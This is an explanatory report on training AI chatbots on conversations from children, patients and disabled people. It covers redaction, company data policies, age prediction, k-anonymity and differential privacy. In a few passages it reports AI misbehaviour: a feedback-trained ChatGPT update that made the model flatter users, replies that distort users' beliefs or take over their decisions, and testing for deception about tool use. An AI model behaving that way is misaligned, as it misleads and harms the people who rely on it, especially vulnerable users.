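# Training AI on conversations from children, patients and disabled people, and the limits of anonymisation

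## How conversations become training data, and whose need special care

Companies that run AI chatbots store users' conversations and use many of them to improve the underlying models. These users include children, patients, disabled people and adults in crisis. Their conversations are unusually revealing, but also unusually useful to a developer who wants a chatbot to treat such people well. Whether a company can use the conversations safely depends largely on how well removing names protects these users, and on what the company does with the text afterwards.

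### What an interaction log holds

An interaction log is the stored record of a person's use of an AI system. It consists mainly of messages and replies, but it can also hold other data. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, which covers ChatGPT, lists uploaded files, images, audio and video, data from connected services, the user's internet address, device, time zone and general location, and any feedback on replies. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers the Gemini chatbot, adds recordings of live voice sessions, screens the user shares and, on phones, contacts and call and message logs. Gemini can also turn on by accident when a noise sounds like its wake phrase, so a log may contain speech that nobody meant to send.

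The text of a conversation usually reveals the most. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chat supplies context that a form or a search query leaves out. The fact that someone has HIV is already sensitive, and a conversation about living with it may also reveal that the person caught it by injecting drugs.

### One conversation, from storage to review

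Take an invented user who opens a chatbot at three in the morning and types:

> I'm Daniel Okafor, 41, I drive the school bus in Millbrook. I have Fabry disease and I stopped my infusions when Karen left in March. Haven't slept since Sunday. Is it dangerous to just not start again? I'm on 555-0142 if someone can ring me.

Fabry disease is a rare inherited disorder, and the infusions replace an enzyme his body lacks. The chatbot replies with tips for better sleep. He taps the thumbs-down button, writes that he was asking about the infusions, and gets a better answer.

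The company now has the exchange on file. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, and it holds chats for 72 hours even when the user has switched saving off. The company then decides which chats to use. All six large US developers that King and colleagues studied train on chats by default, so this one probably qualifies unless the driver has found a way to opt out. Developers also filter chats according to what they need them for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, left out temporary chats, business traffic and every conversation with an attached file, because its software could not process the files.

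Software also strips out identifying details, though developers differ in how much they promise. The list in Microsoft's *You’re in control*, a page for users of its Copilot chatbot, runs to names, phone numbers, device and account identifiers, postal and email addresses, and "sensitive personal data". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, commits itself in Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* to unlinking chats from the user's ID and to filtering or obscuring sensitive data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* contains a vaguer commitment, to "reduce the amount of personal information" in training sets. After a typical redaction tool has run, the driver's message might look like this:

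> I'm NAME, AGE, I drive the school bus in PLACE. I have Fabry disease and I stopped my infusions when NAME left in DATE. Haven't slept since DATE. Is it dangerous to just not start again? I'm on PHONE if someone can ring me.

Some chats also go to human reviewers. Google's reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before an outside contractor sees it, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their history. OpenAI also keeps chats that a user deletes if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account for training.

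Disconnecting a chat from an account does not change the words in it. If that were the only step, the reviewer would still see Daniel Okafor's name and phone number, because he typed them. King and colleagues cite press interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta, the owner of Facebook, and routinely saw identifiable information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chat data the workers shared.

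### What redaction achieves

The second version of the message is de-identified, which means that details such as names and addresses have been removed or masked. De-identification doesn't guarantee that nobody can identify the person. Anyone in Millbrook who knows a school bus driver whose partner left in the spring can recognise the person without a name, and the disease would confirm it. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a tool of the same name that replaces personal details before a message reaches a chatbot. It lists rare medical conditions, writing style, unusual jobs and combinations of harmless-looking facts among the clues that the tool does not detect.

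Pseudonymisation replaces a person's identity with a code that keeps his records linked. The driver becomes user 48213 in all his chats. Researchers like this because they can follow a person over time, for instance to see whether he went back to treatment. But each new conversation also adds detail to the same file. If he once pasted in a CV and the software failed to remove his name, all his conversations can be linked to that name.

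Anonymisation means changing data so that no one can reasonably link it to a person. The term describes a result, which no particular method guarantees. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports a test on chat histories from which the researchers had removed names and every explicit statement users made about their own demographics. A language model still inferred users' country of residence with a score of 0.86 out of 1, and their gender with 0.76, on a measure that combines how often its guesses were right with how many of the users in each category it found. Country and gender alone do not identify anyone, but they narrow the group of people a user could belong to, and a rare illness narrows that group much further.

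Heavier masking protects privacy better but can ruin the data. *CAPID* (2026), on context-aware redaction, gives the example of a warehouse supervisor whose back hurts from lifting heavy boxes. Generic masking hides his occupation and his health problem, which removes much of what an adviser would need to answer his question. In the driver's case, masking the disease and the infusions would protect his privacy more than masking his name, but no doctor could then answer his question, and a model could learn very little from it.

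### Where the text ends up

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that during training the model predicts the next word of a text, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The driver's chat can reach a model by several routes, some of which don't change its weights.

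The most direct route is to use the chat as an example to imitate. A reviewer writes a good answer about stopping the infusions, and the developer trains the chatbot to give similar answers to messages like his. His message is part of the training example, so it affects the chatbot's weights. Models sometimes retain particular training examples, which researchers call memorisation, and an outsider can sometimes recover them. This route therefore carries the clearest privacy risk. The training is also hard to reverse, because deleting the log afterwards does not change the weights.

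His thumbs-down can also help train a second model, known as a preference model or reward model. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers commonly train such a model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its scores as a reward when they train the chatbot. The driver's words go into the reward model, which the public cannot normally query, and the chatbot receives only scores. That probably lowers the privacy risk, but it creates a different risk, because the chatbot learns whatever users happen to reward. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, and later listed it among the changes that may together have made the model flatter its users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that the developers of a chatbot in public use judged predictions of user reactions too biased to serve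 as a direct reward, and used them to rank candidate replies instead.

The driver's complaint that he had asked about the infusions also counts as feedback, even without the button. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system in which one language model reads users' conversations with a coding assistant and scores each user reply as a judgement on the previous answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use no scores. They show the model the user's follow-up and train it away from the words in its original answer that now look less likely. Such signals are noisy. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that they helped on short questions but not on long, complex ones. For privacy, this kind of training resembles imitation, because the user's own words guide the change in the weights.

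Using a conversation to test a model, unlike training on it, does not change the model's weights. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and the researchers published only aggregate figures. The company could delete the driver's chat the day after using it as a test, but it would have to store the chat until then, and someone could leak it.

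Testing can only partly replace training, for two reasons. First, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that affects only people with a rare disease could easily be rarer than that. Second, a developer who finds a failure will want to fix it, and the failed conversation is the most convenient training material for doing so.

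Developers also use logs to train safety classifiers, which are separate models that flag dangerous messages or replies. A classifier typically returns a label or a score rather than text, so an outsider can extract much less from it than from a chatbot. But users may have less choice about this kind of training. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safeguard models, and it lists this separately from training that users have agreed to. A message about abandoning treatment after days without sleep seems more likely than most to be flagged, so opting out may protect people least when they disclose the most.

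### Who counts as a vulnerable user

A vulnerable user is someone less able than most people to protect their own interests when using an AI system. This vulnerability is lasting for a young child or someone with advanced dementia, but probably temporary for the bus driver. His diagnosis was the same in January as it is in March, but in January he still had a partner and a treatment routine.

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) use changes of this kind to argue against lists of protected groups. They argue that such a list can never be complete and that its groups overlap, so it is unclear which group's rules should apply to, for example, a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. They add that a person may be vulnerable in some respects but not others, such as someone who is hard to mislead about facts but quick to form an attachment.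 They propose looking instead at the user's condition, the topic, how the relationship with the chatbot is developing, and the design of the product. Age or diagnosis would raise the starting level of protection without deciding everything.

Counts based on what people write suggest how many vulnerable people a list of vulnerable groups could miss. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, a category that covers people in acute crisis or imminent danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Based on the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite, that is roughly 1.2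 million people a week. Neither count depended on anyone's age or medical record. Some of these people would belong to a listed group anyway, but we can't tell from these figures what share.

Group membership still matters when a conversation shows no sign of danger. For example, Xu and colleagues write that a chatbot may shape minors' expectations of relationships before they are able to question it. A child may write nothing alarming, in which case age is the only sign of risk. An adult in the early stages of dementia could also be at risk without writing anything alarming.

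Xu and colleagues focus on how a chatbot should respond in the moment, and they want any assessment of a user to lapse when the situation passes. Stored logs can outlast the situation. By May the driver may be sleeping well and back on his infusions, while a reviewed copy of his worst night remains on file for up to three years. To set such logs aside, a company must first find them, which means running software over people's most private messages and giving some of them a label such as "suicidal". The labels will often be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that conversations of this kind are so rare that a detector able to catch a useful share of them will also raise some false alarms.

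### Harm from using the logs, and harm from leaving them out

Using these people's logs can expose them, through a reviewer, a leak or the model itself. It can also train a chatbot to give harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. The finding covers users in general, but if people in crisis rate replies the same way, training on their ratings would push a model towards replies that harm them.

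Excluding these conversations is also risky. A developer who discards every chat about suicide, serious illness or childhood will train a model mostly on conversations with healthy adults who have ordinary problems, but other people will use it too. This mismatch between training data and use is called distribution shift. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that chatbots were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users across the models and subjects tested, but it does not show that missing training data caused the gap.

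OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations is better evidence that logs can help. The company used data from real conversations to learn where ChatGPT was failing people in distress, then retrained the model. It estimates that this reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. More than 170 clinicians also contributed by rating replies and writing ideal answers. Unfortunately, the published figures do not separate the effect of the logs from that of the clinicians' work. The difference matters for privacy, because an answer that a psychiatrist writes for an invented patient does not put anyone's log at risk.

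## What company policies say about training on chats from children and patients

A few companies' policies don't allow training on chats from children or patients, usually only in certain products. The most detailed comparison of company policies is the audit by King and colleagues at Stanford University.

### The Stanford audit

The team read 28 documents from six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened new accounts to collect the notices shown at sign-up. They then labelled passages by hand against a fixed list of practices. Most of the list came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest privacy law in the US, which binds all six companies. The Act lets Californians see, correct and delete their data and limit the use of sensitive data, but it does not stop companies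 from collecting such data. The policies date from May 2025, apart from a later change at Anthropic.

King and colleagues found that all six companies train on consumer chats by default, but the evidence for Amazon was thin. Its written policies did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in the chat window. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft named the kinds of personal detail it removes from chats before training. Business customers were usually exempt from training by default, which the team calls a two-tier system.

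King and colleagues' audit found that four of the six companies "appear to include" children's chats in training. Of the four, only Google had an explicit rule, and it trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. King and colleagues reasoned that the other three, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, accept users from the age of 13 and describe no separate treatment for them, so they probably train on teenagers' chats as they do on everyone else's. OpenAI's later pages confirm that it does. The inference is weaker for Amazon, because the audit lists it as accepting 13-year-olds in the text but refusing them in the summary table.

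Microsoft let teenagers use its chatbot but did not train on chats from signed-in users under 18. Anthropic allowed only adults, though it did not check users' ages. The audit left out smaller companies such as Character.AI, so it covers only some of the chatbots that children use.

### Where the companies stand in late 2026

Barrett (2026) reported in September, in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations by default. In the table, the entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come mainly from the companies' current pages. The other four rows come from the audit and may be out of date.

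| Company | As of | Trains on consumer chats by default | Opt-out | How long it keeps chats | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Accepts from 13; trains on linked teenagers' chats by default |
| Anthropic | Late 2026 | User chooses; the audit counts this as yes | Yes | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Adults only (May 2025) |
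| Google | May 2025 | Yes | Yes, but no clear route | 18 months by default; 3 years if a reviewer has seen them | Trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in |
| Microsoft | May 2025 | Yes | Yes | For a limited time | Accepts teenagers; no training if they are signed in |
| Meta | May 2025 | Yes | None stated | No stated limit | Accepts from 13; no separate rule stated |
| Amazon | May 2025 | Apparently | None stated | Indefinitely | Unclear |

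Opting out does not keep every chat out of training. At OpenAI, it covers only new conversations, and if a user then rates a reply, the whole conversation may be used for training. If the bus driver with Fabry disease had opted out, his thumbs-down would have undone that choice for the chat he rated. Anthropic's opt-out also covers older chats, but the company does not remove them from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Both companies offer a temporary or "incognito" chat that is not used for ordinary training.

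Schools and hospitals can get better terms than consumers. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ChatGPT Edu, ChatGPT for Teachers and ChatGPT for Healthcare among the products whose data it does not use for training by default. AiNews reports that Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms did not apply to Claude for Education. These exemptions cover only chats on the institution's account, so a student who asks about self-harm on a personal account gets the consumer default, even if they use the university's account for essays.

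### Health chats

Health in ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer health product, lets people connect medical records and data from fitness apps. When it first appeared in January 2026, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its products, on conversations held there. That month, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, warned that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026).

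OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the wider release in July, repeated the promise not to train on connected records or any conversation that used them, whatever training setting the user had chosen. The rule was still on OpenAI's help page at the start of November.

OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November, now excludes only the records themselves from training. Conversations that refer to them, and content derived from them, may be used if the person's general training setting allows it, which it does by default. A blood test from the hospital stays out, but a reply telling the user that her potassium has risen since March could be used. OpenAI's stated reason is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant", which is the simplest form of the argument for inclusion. A user who wants the old protection has to turn training off for all her chats.

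Even the earlier promise probably covered only a small share of health conversations. OpenAI reported in July that more than 300 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health, while the health product was open only to some users in the US. Among people with early access, over 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the dedicated space. People ask about their health while doing other things, such as planning a meal, so a rule that protects one part of a product won't cover most of what they disclose.

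### Teenagers' chats

OpenAI lets a parent link their account to a teenager's and manage some of its settings, including whether the company may train on the teenager's chats. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed this setting as off by default. By the end of November its successor, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed it as on by default, as does Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. OpenAI may have changed the default or corrected a mistake on the page. Either way, a parent who checked in August and left the setting alone could now be wrong about whether it is on.

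Health in ChatGPT was only for adults when it launched in July. It is now on by default for eligible teenagers too, although they must still choose to connect any records. Under these rules, OpenAI may train on a 15-year-old's conversations about her medical records if she connects them and nobody changes a setting.

Parents can also lose this control easily. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. The link also ends when OpenAI's system decides that the account belongs to an adult, so mistaking a teenager for an adult would remove the parent's control.

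### How companies tell minors from adults

The simplest way to check age is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can easily give a false one. That would defeat both Microsoft's exclusion of under-18s and Anthropic's ban on them. Microsoft's rule also doesn't protect a child who uses the chatbot without signing in.

OpenAI also predicts users' ages from their behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may use the general topics a person discusses, when and how they use the service, and the age of the account. The prediction can override the birth date the person gave. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved the accounts of people it judges to be under 18 to a version called ChatGPT for Teens. In its early plans, OpenAI promised to treat people as under 18 when it was unsure of their age.

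If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age.

The only published error rate comes from The Decoder, which cited the Wall Street Journal in reporting that OpenAI's system classed minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. It also reported that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults. The figure dates from early in the system's use, so the error rate may have fallen since.

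There seems to be no public figure for how often the system mistakes adults for minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. Even a low rate would affect many people, because adults far outnumber minors. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users a week and wrongly flagged 5% of them, a rate invented for this example, 35 million adults would be in the teenage version alongside the 88 million minors the system caught. More than a quarter of the accounts there would then belong to adults. OpenAI could lower the 12% figure by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then flag more adults.

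Errors are also hard for families to correct. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says a parent cannot verify a teenager's age for them. If the system wrongly classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the parent loses control of the training setting until the teenager verifies their age and relinks the accounts.

OpenAI already estimates users' ages, but it has not published a commitment to use those estimates to keep teenagers' chats out of training. The protections it lists for teenage accounts include limiting sexual and violent content and not showing advertisements, but they do not include excluding chats from training. Better age prediction would therefore not by itself keep teenagers' chats out.

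### Identifying people in order to leave them out

To exclude one group, a company has to sort all its users. OpenAI's age-prediction system examines the habits of adults as well as teenagers. This is a form of attribute inference, like guessing gender or country from logs without names. Adults can stop OpenAI from predicting their age by verifying it through another company, Persona, if that option is available to them, but they have to give Persona a selfie or an identity document.

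This may be a reasonable trade-off for protecting children from harmful content. It is less convincing as a privacy measure, because adults have to reveal more about themselves so that the company can use less data about children.

Illness and disability are harder to handle than age. None of the consumer settings described on these companies' pages marks a user as disabled or seriously ill, so companies rarely exclude such users from training as a group. Health in ChatGPT does let people list their conditions and medications, so OpenAI holds this information about some users. According to *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI uses the list to understand their current circumstances, but the page describes no exclusion from training based on a diagnosis.

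A company could ask disabled users to identify themselves so that it could exclude their chats from training, but it would then hold a list of disabled users that would be dangerous if leaked. It could instead try to detect conditions from what people write. Screening everyone's conversations for signs of dementia would be far more intrusive than estimating their ages, and the people this screening missed might be the least able to notice and object.

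Account settings also reflect the person typing, who may not be the person at risk. If a mother uses her ordinary adult account to ask about her disabled son's seizures, an age check would not show that the conversation concerns a child, and her son has no setting of his own to change.

King and colleagues recommend that companies train on a chat only if the user has actively agreed, and never opt children in by default. Most people leave default settings alone, so most vulnerable users' chats would stay out of training without anyone having to identify those users as vulnerable. This looks better for privacy than detecting vulnerable groups and excluding them, though a child could still press "agree".

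If developers could train only on chats from people who opted in, they would lose a lot of data. The people who opted in might also differ from those who didn't, so a model could learn little from patients or disabled people.

### What the policies leave out

Policies mostly describe what a company permits itself to do. A company whose policy says it "may" train on chats could be training on every eligible chat or on one in a thousand. OpenAI doesn't name the tools it uses to reduce personal information in its training data, or publish how much they miss. King and colleagues point out that other developers may filter chats without disclosing it.

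A policy that clearly excludes some chats from training is better evidence of what a company does than one that broadly permits training. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks its stated privacy practices. That gives Microsoft a reason to honour its rule on signed-in teenagers, even though outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The commission's power is less useful if a company changes its rule first. King and colleagues found that companies usually email customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy, but not about changes to the secondary pages that contain many of the details on AI training.

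None of these documents gives the share of training conversations that come from minors, or the share that concern someone's illness. OpenAI could probably estimate both, because it already estimates how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and it sorts accounts by age.

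## Mathematical results on hiding people in small groups

Each fact that redaction leaves in a chat narrows the group of people who could have written it. Privacy researchers call this group the anonymity set. Its size depends mostly on how common the person's traits are, so the same redaction software can hide one user among thousands of people and another among only a few.

### Counting the people who fit

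An invented 14-year-old girl in a city of 500,000 asks a chatbot about a condition that affects one person in 2,000. If 1.2% of the residents are 14, that is 6,000 people, about 3,000 of them girls. At a rate of one in 2,000, the expected number of those girls with the condition is 1.5. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) write this calculation as k = n × p, where n is the population, p is the probability that a person in it has all the traits, and k is the expected number of matches.

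A woman in her forties who asks about back pain is much harder to identify. If 13% of the residents are in their forties, half of those are women, and one in ten of those women has back pain, about 3,250 people fit her description.

The figure of 1.5 is an average over many such cities. We already know that one girl has the condition, because she wrote the message, and the chance that none of the other 2,999 girls has it is about 22%. If she also mentions which of the city's 20 equally large schools she attends, the chance that she is the only match rises to about 93%. A detail that narrows the search equally for the woman, such as her district, still leaves about 160 people.

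These calculations assume that the traits are independent, meaning that having one makes another neither more nor less likely, but this is often false. Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions both autism and social anxiety. About 10% of people have social anxiety, but 50% of autistic people do, so multiplying by 10% gives a group one-fifth of its true size. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, accept this error because it errs on the side of overstating the risk of identification.

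The estimate can also be too high. If the girl's condition usually starts after 60, she has far fewer than 1.5 expected matches. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a Chicago postcode that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. A 40-year-old there was much easier to find than national age statistics would suggest.

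As Zheng and colleagues explain, an anonymity set of one means that someone who already knows the relevant facts about the girl could recognise her. It does not mean that any stranger could find her. Her classmates, teachers and relatives know her age and school, and some know her diagnosis. Children, patients and disabled people probably have more such people around them than most adults do, because schools, clinics and carers hold information about them.

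### How ordinary facts identify people

Common traits can also identify a person when enough of them are combined. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of people in the US had a combination of five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth that probably nobody else shared. With the town in place of the postcode, the share was 53%, and with the county it was 18%. Golle repeated the postcode calculation with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%.

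These shares are high because there are far more combinations than people. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, five postcodes, two sexes and a century of birth dates give 365,000 combinations, but the city had only 54,805 voters. Sweeney bought the voter list, which included names and addresses, for $20. Many states distributed hospital records that contained the same three facts without names, so anyone with both lists could match diagnoses to names.

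Less precise data makes people with common traits much harder to identify. If the voter list had given only the year of birth, Cambridge would have had 1,000 combinations, with an average of 55 voters each. This change would protect the girl less, because the estimate of 1.5 matches already uses only her age in years.

Location data are harder to anonymise by making them coarser. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied the mobile phone records of 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving an hour and the area around a phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them. Uniqueness fell only as the 1/10 power of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by about a fifth. The share varies between datasets. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports nearly 75% for four points in the Chinese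 city of Shenzhen.

Chat histories can contain similar points, such as a hospital appointment on Tuesday morning or a school concert on Thursday evening. If a company keeps the woman's chats together under a code, her anonymity set shrinks with each such point, even though nothing about her is rare.

### Why k-anonymity works badly for chats

The best-known rule for preventing this kind of identification is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k − 1 others on its quasi-identifiers, which are facts such as age, sex and postcode that can identify someone in combination. The table's owner makes values less precise until enough records match, and can delete any that still don't.

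Both steps lose useful information when a condition is rare. To get at least ten expected matches for the girl within her city, the owner could hide her sex and replace her age with "12 to 17". That gives about 18 matches, but the right advice for a 12-year-old may be wrong for a 17-year-old. Deleting her record would protect her better, but it would remove one of the few examples of a teenager with her condition.

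Chats add a more basic problem because almost any phrase in them could be a quasi-identifier, whereas the owner of a hospital table can list in advance which columns are quasi-identifiers. In the bus driver's message, "Karen left in March" is a quasi-identifier, and no census records how many people it fits.

Zheng and colleagues built BRANCH, a tool that estimates k from text. A language model picks out the personal facts, determines which depend on others, estimates a probability for each, and combines the probabilities. On a test set of Reddit posts and 40 real chatbot conversations, the best version's estimate was within a factor of five of the researchers' own figure 73% of the time. That is a good result, since those figures ranged from one person to 56 million. But the tool made about 12% of the texts look safer than they were, so a company that used it to select chats for training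 would probably include some identifiable ones. Newer models may do better.

Li and colleagues adapted BRANCH for a system that rewrites questions before they reach a chatbot. When their version lacks the information to estimate a population, it uses 400 million, roughly the number of English speakers. A trait too unusual to appear in public statistics could therefore make someone look well hidden. They acknowledge that they did not calibrate their estimates against real population figures.

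### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids the need to decide which facts are identifying. It limits how much the result of a process, such as training a model, can depend on any one person's data. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, give the usual definition. A randomised process M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outcomes S,

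> Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Suppose M is the training of a chatbot, D₁ includes the girl's chat, and D₂ leaves it out. S could be the outcome that the trained model completes a sentence about her with her diagnosis. Including her chat can multiply the chance of that outcome by at most e^ε. Leaving it out also cannot raise the chance of any outcome by more than that factor. Developers enforce these limits mainly by adding random noise.

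A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the girl's chat was in the training data. The table shows how sure the attacker could become, at most, by studying the model.

| ε | Largest probability ratio, e^ε | Attacker's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
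| 10 | About 22,000 | 99.995% |

Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and the protection the higher values provide is less clear.

Unlike k-anonymity's, the guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows. But it covers only the output of the process, so it does not help if someone steals the stored chats. It also allows conclusions about groups. If a model learns from thousands of patients that a condition causes fatigue, anyone who knows the girl has that condition can infer that she is probably tired, even if the company never used her chat.

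For very small groups, the noise that protects people also hides most of the useful information. If a hospital publishes the number of residents who fit each description, with ε set to 0.5, a standard method adds random error that keeps each published figure within about 6 of the true number 95% of the time. That hardly matters for 3,250 women with back pain. But if only two girls fit a description, the published figure could easily be anything from −4 to 8.

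### Protecting one conversation or one person

A developer has to choose what "one person's data" means in the definition. Event-level protection covers a single event, such as one conversation, while user-level protection covers everything a person contributed. Near and Darais argue that this choice is in many ways more important to real privacy than the value of ε.

They illustrate this with a customer who bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes sold in a month. Event-level protection hides whether the customer bought one latte more or fewer, but it may not hide whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those totals differ by far more than one purchase.

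The same applies to chats. Suppose a company trains a model with an ε of 0.5 per conversation, and the girl has had 20 conversations about her condition. Removing one of them can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^0.5, or about 1.65. Removing all 20 can change it by a factor of up to e^(0.5 × 20) = e^10, or about 22,000. These are upper limits, and a real attacker might learn much less. But a limit of 22,000 guarantees her almost no privacy, even though the company could truthfully advertise an ε of 0.5.

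The woman who asked once about her back still has the full protection of ε = 0.5. Event-level guarantees are therefore weakest for the people who use a chatbot most, who may include lonely teenagers and people with chronic illnesses.

A company can offer user-level protection by capping the number of conversations it takes from each user and adding more noise. To keep the girl's total ε at 0.5 with all 20 conversations included, it would have to train with an ε of 0.025 per conversation. A lower cap requires less noise but loses more data. With a cap of two, the company would discard 18 of her conversations.

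In practice a "user" is usually an account. If the girl's parents also ask about her condition from their own accounts, a user-level guarantee treats the family as three separate people. With an ε of 0.5 for each account, the limit on what the model can reveal about the girl rises from 1.65 to about 4.5.

### Why accuracy can require remembering rare cases

Noise makes models less accurate, and for rare cases some of this loss is unavoidable. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proved this for classifiers, which assign a label to each example, such as a diagnosis to a list of symptoms. Feldman measures how far a model has memorised an example's label by comparing how often it gets the label right when trained with and without that example. If the rates are 90% and 20%, the memorisation score is 0.7.

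The argument concerns long-tailed data, in which a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. In such data, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these will turn up again when people use the model, and others are so rare that they almost certainly won't. A training process cannot tell which is which from a single example. If it ignores all the single examples, it will get the recurring kinds wrong. To come close to the best possible accuracy, it therefore has to memorise the labels of the single examples in general, including those that will never be useful. In its simplest form, the theorem is:

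> error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ (tau) is the expected share of future cases whose kind appeared once in training. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds of case, 50,000 training examples and ten possible labels. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind. The best possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that fails to learn these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

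The proof depends on several assumptions. The model must be unable to work out the labels of many rare kinds from the rest of the data, and the training process must have no advance information about how common each kind is. Learning from one example must also help the model predict others of its kind. Finally, the rare kinds that recur must together make up a noticeable share of all cases. If every kind were either common or vanishingly rare, ignoring the single examples would barely increase the model's error.

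Differential privacy prevents this kind of memorisation, because a model trained with an example must behave much like one trained without it. If ten labels are equally likely, a model that has never seen a particular kind of case guesses correctly 10% of the time. At an ε of 0.5, adding one example can raise this to at most 16.5%. With four examples the maximum is 74%. With five it is about 93%, because the guarantee also limits how far the chance of a wrong answer can fall. The rule that weakens protection for a user with 20 conversations also lets a private model learn about common conditions. Under user-level protection, though, the five examples would have to come from five different patients.

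The people whose data are hardest to protect can also be those for whom a model's accuracy depends most on memorising their data. Removing names does little to hide a girl with a rare condition. Strong differential privacy would hide her much better, but the model could then learn very little from her data.

Feldman also compares two groups whose cases are equally varied, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Even with unlimited memorisation, the best possible error rate is about 1.8% for the larger group and 11.3% for the smaller. Capping the memorisation score at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. Feldman suggests that developers could even out these increases in error by setting a different ε for each group, if the gain in accuracy justified the extra privacy risk. Children or patients would then get weaker privacy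 than other users, which is hard to defend when exposure could harm them more.

Some people would also take on the risk without helping anyone. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, says that models are likely to memorise all the rare examples, but only some of these make much difference to any test case. So a company could not honestly promise a particular patient that training on her chat would help others like her.

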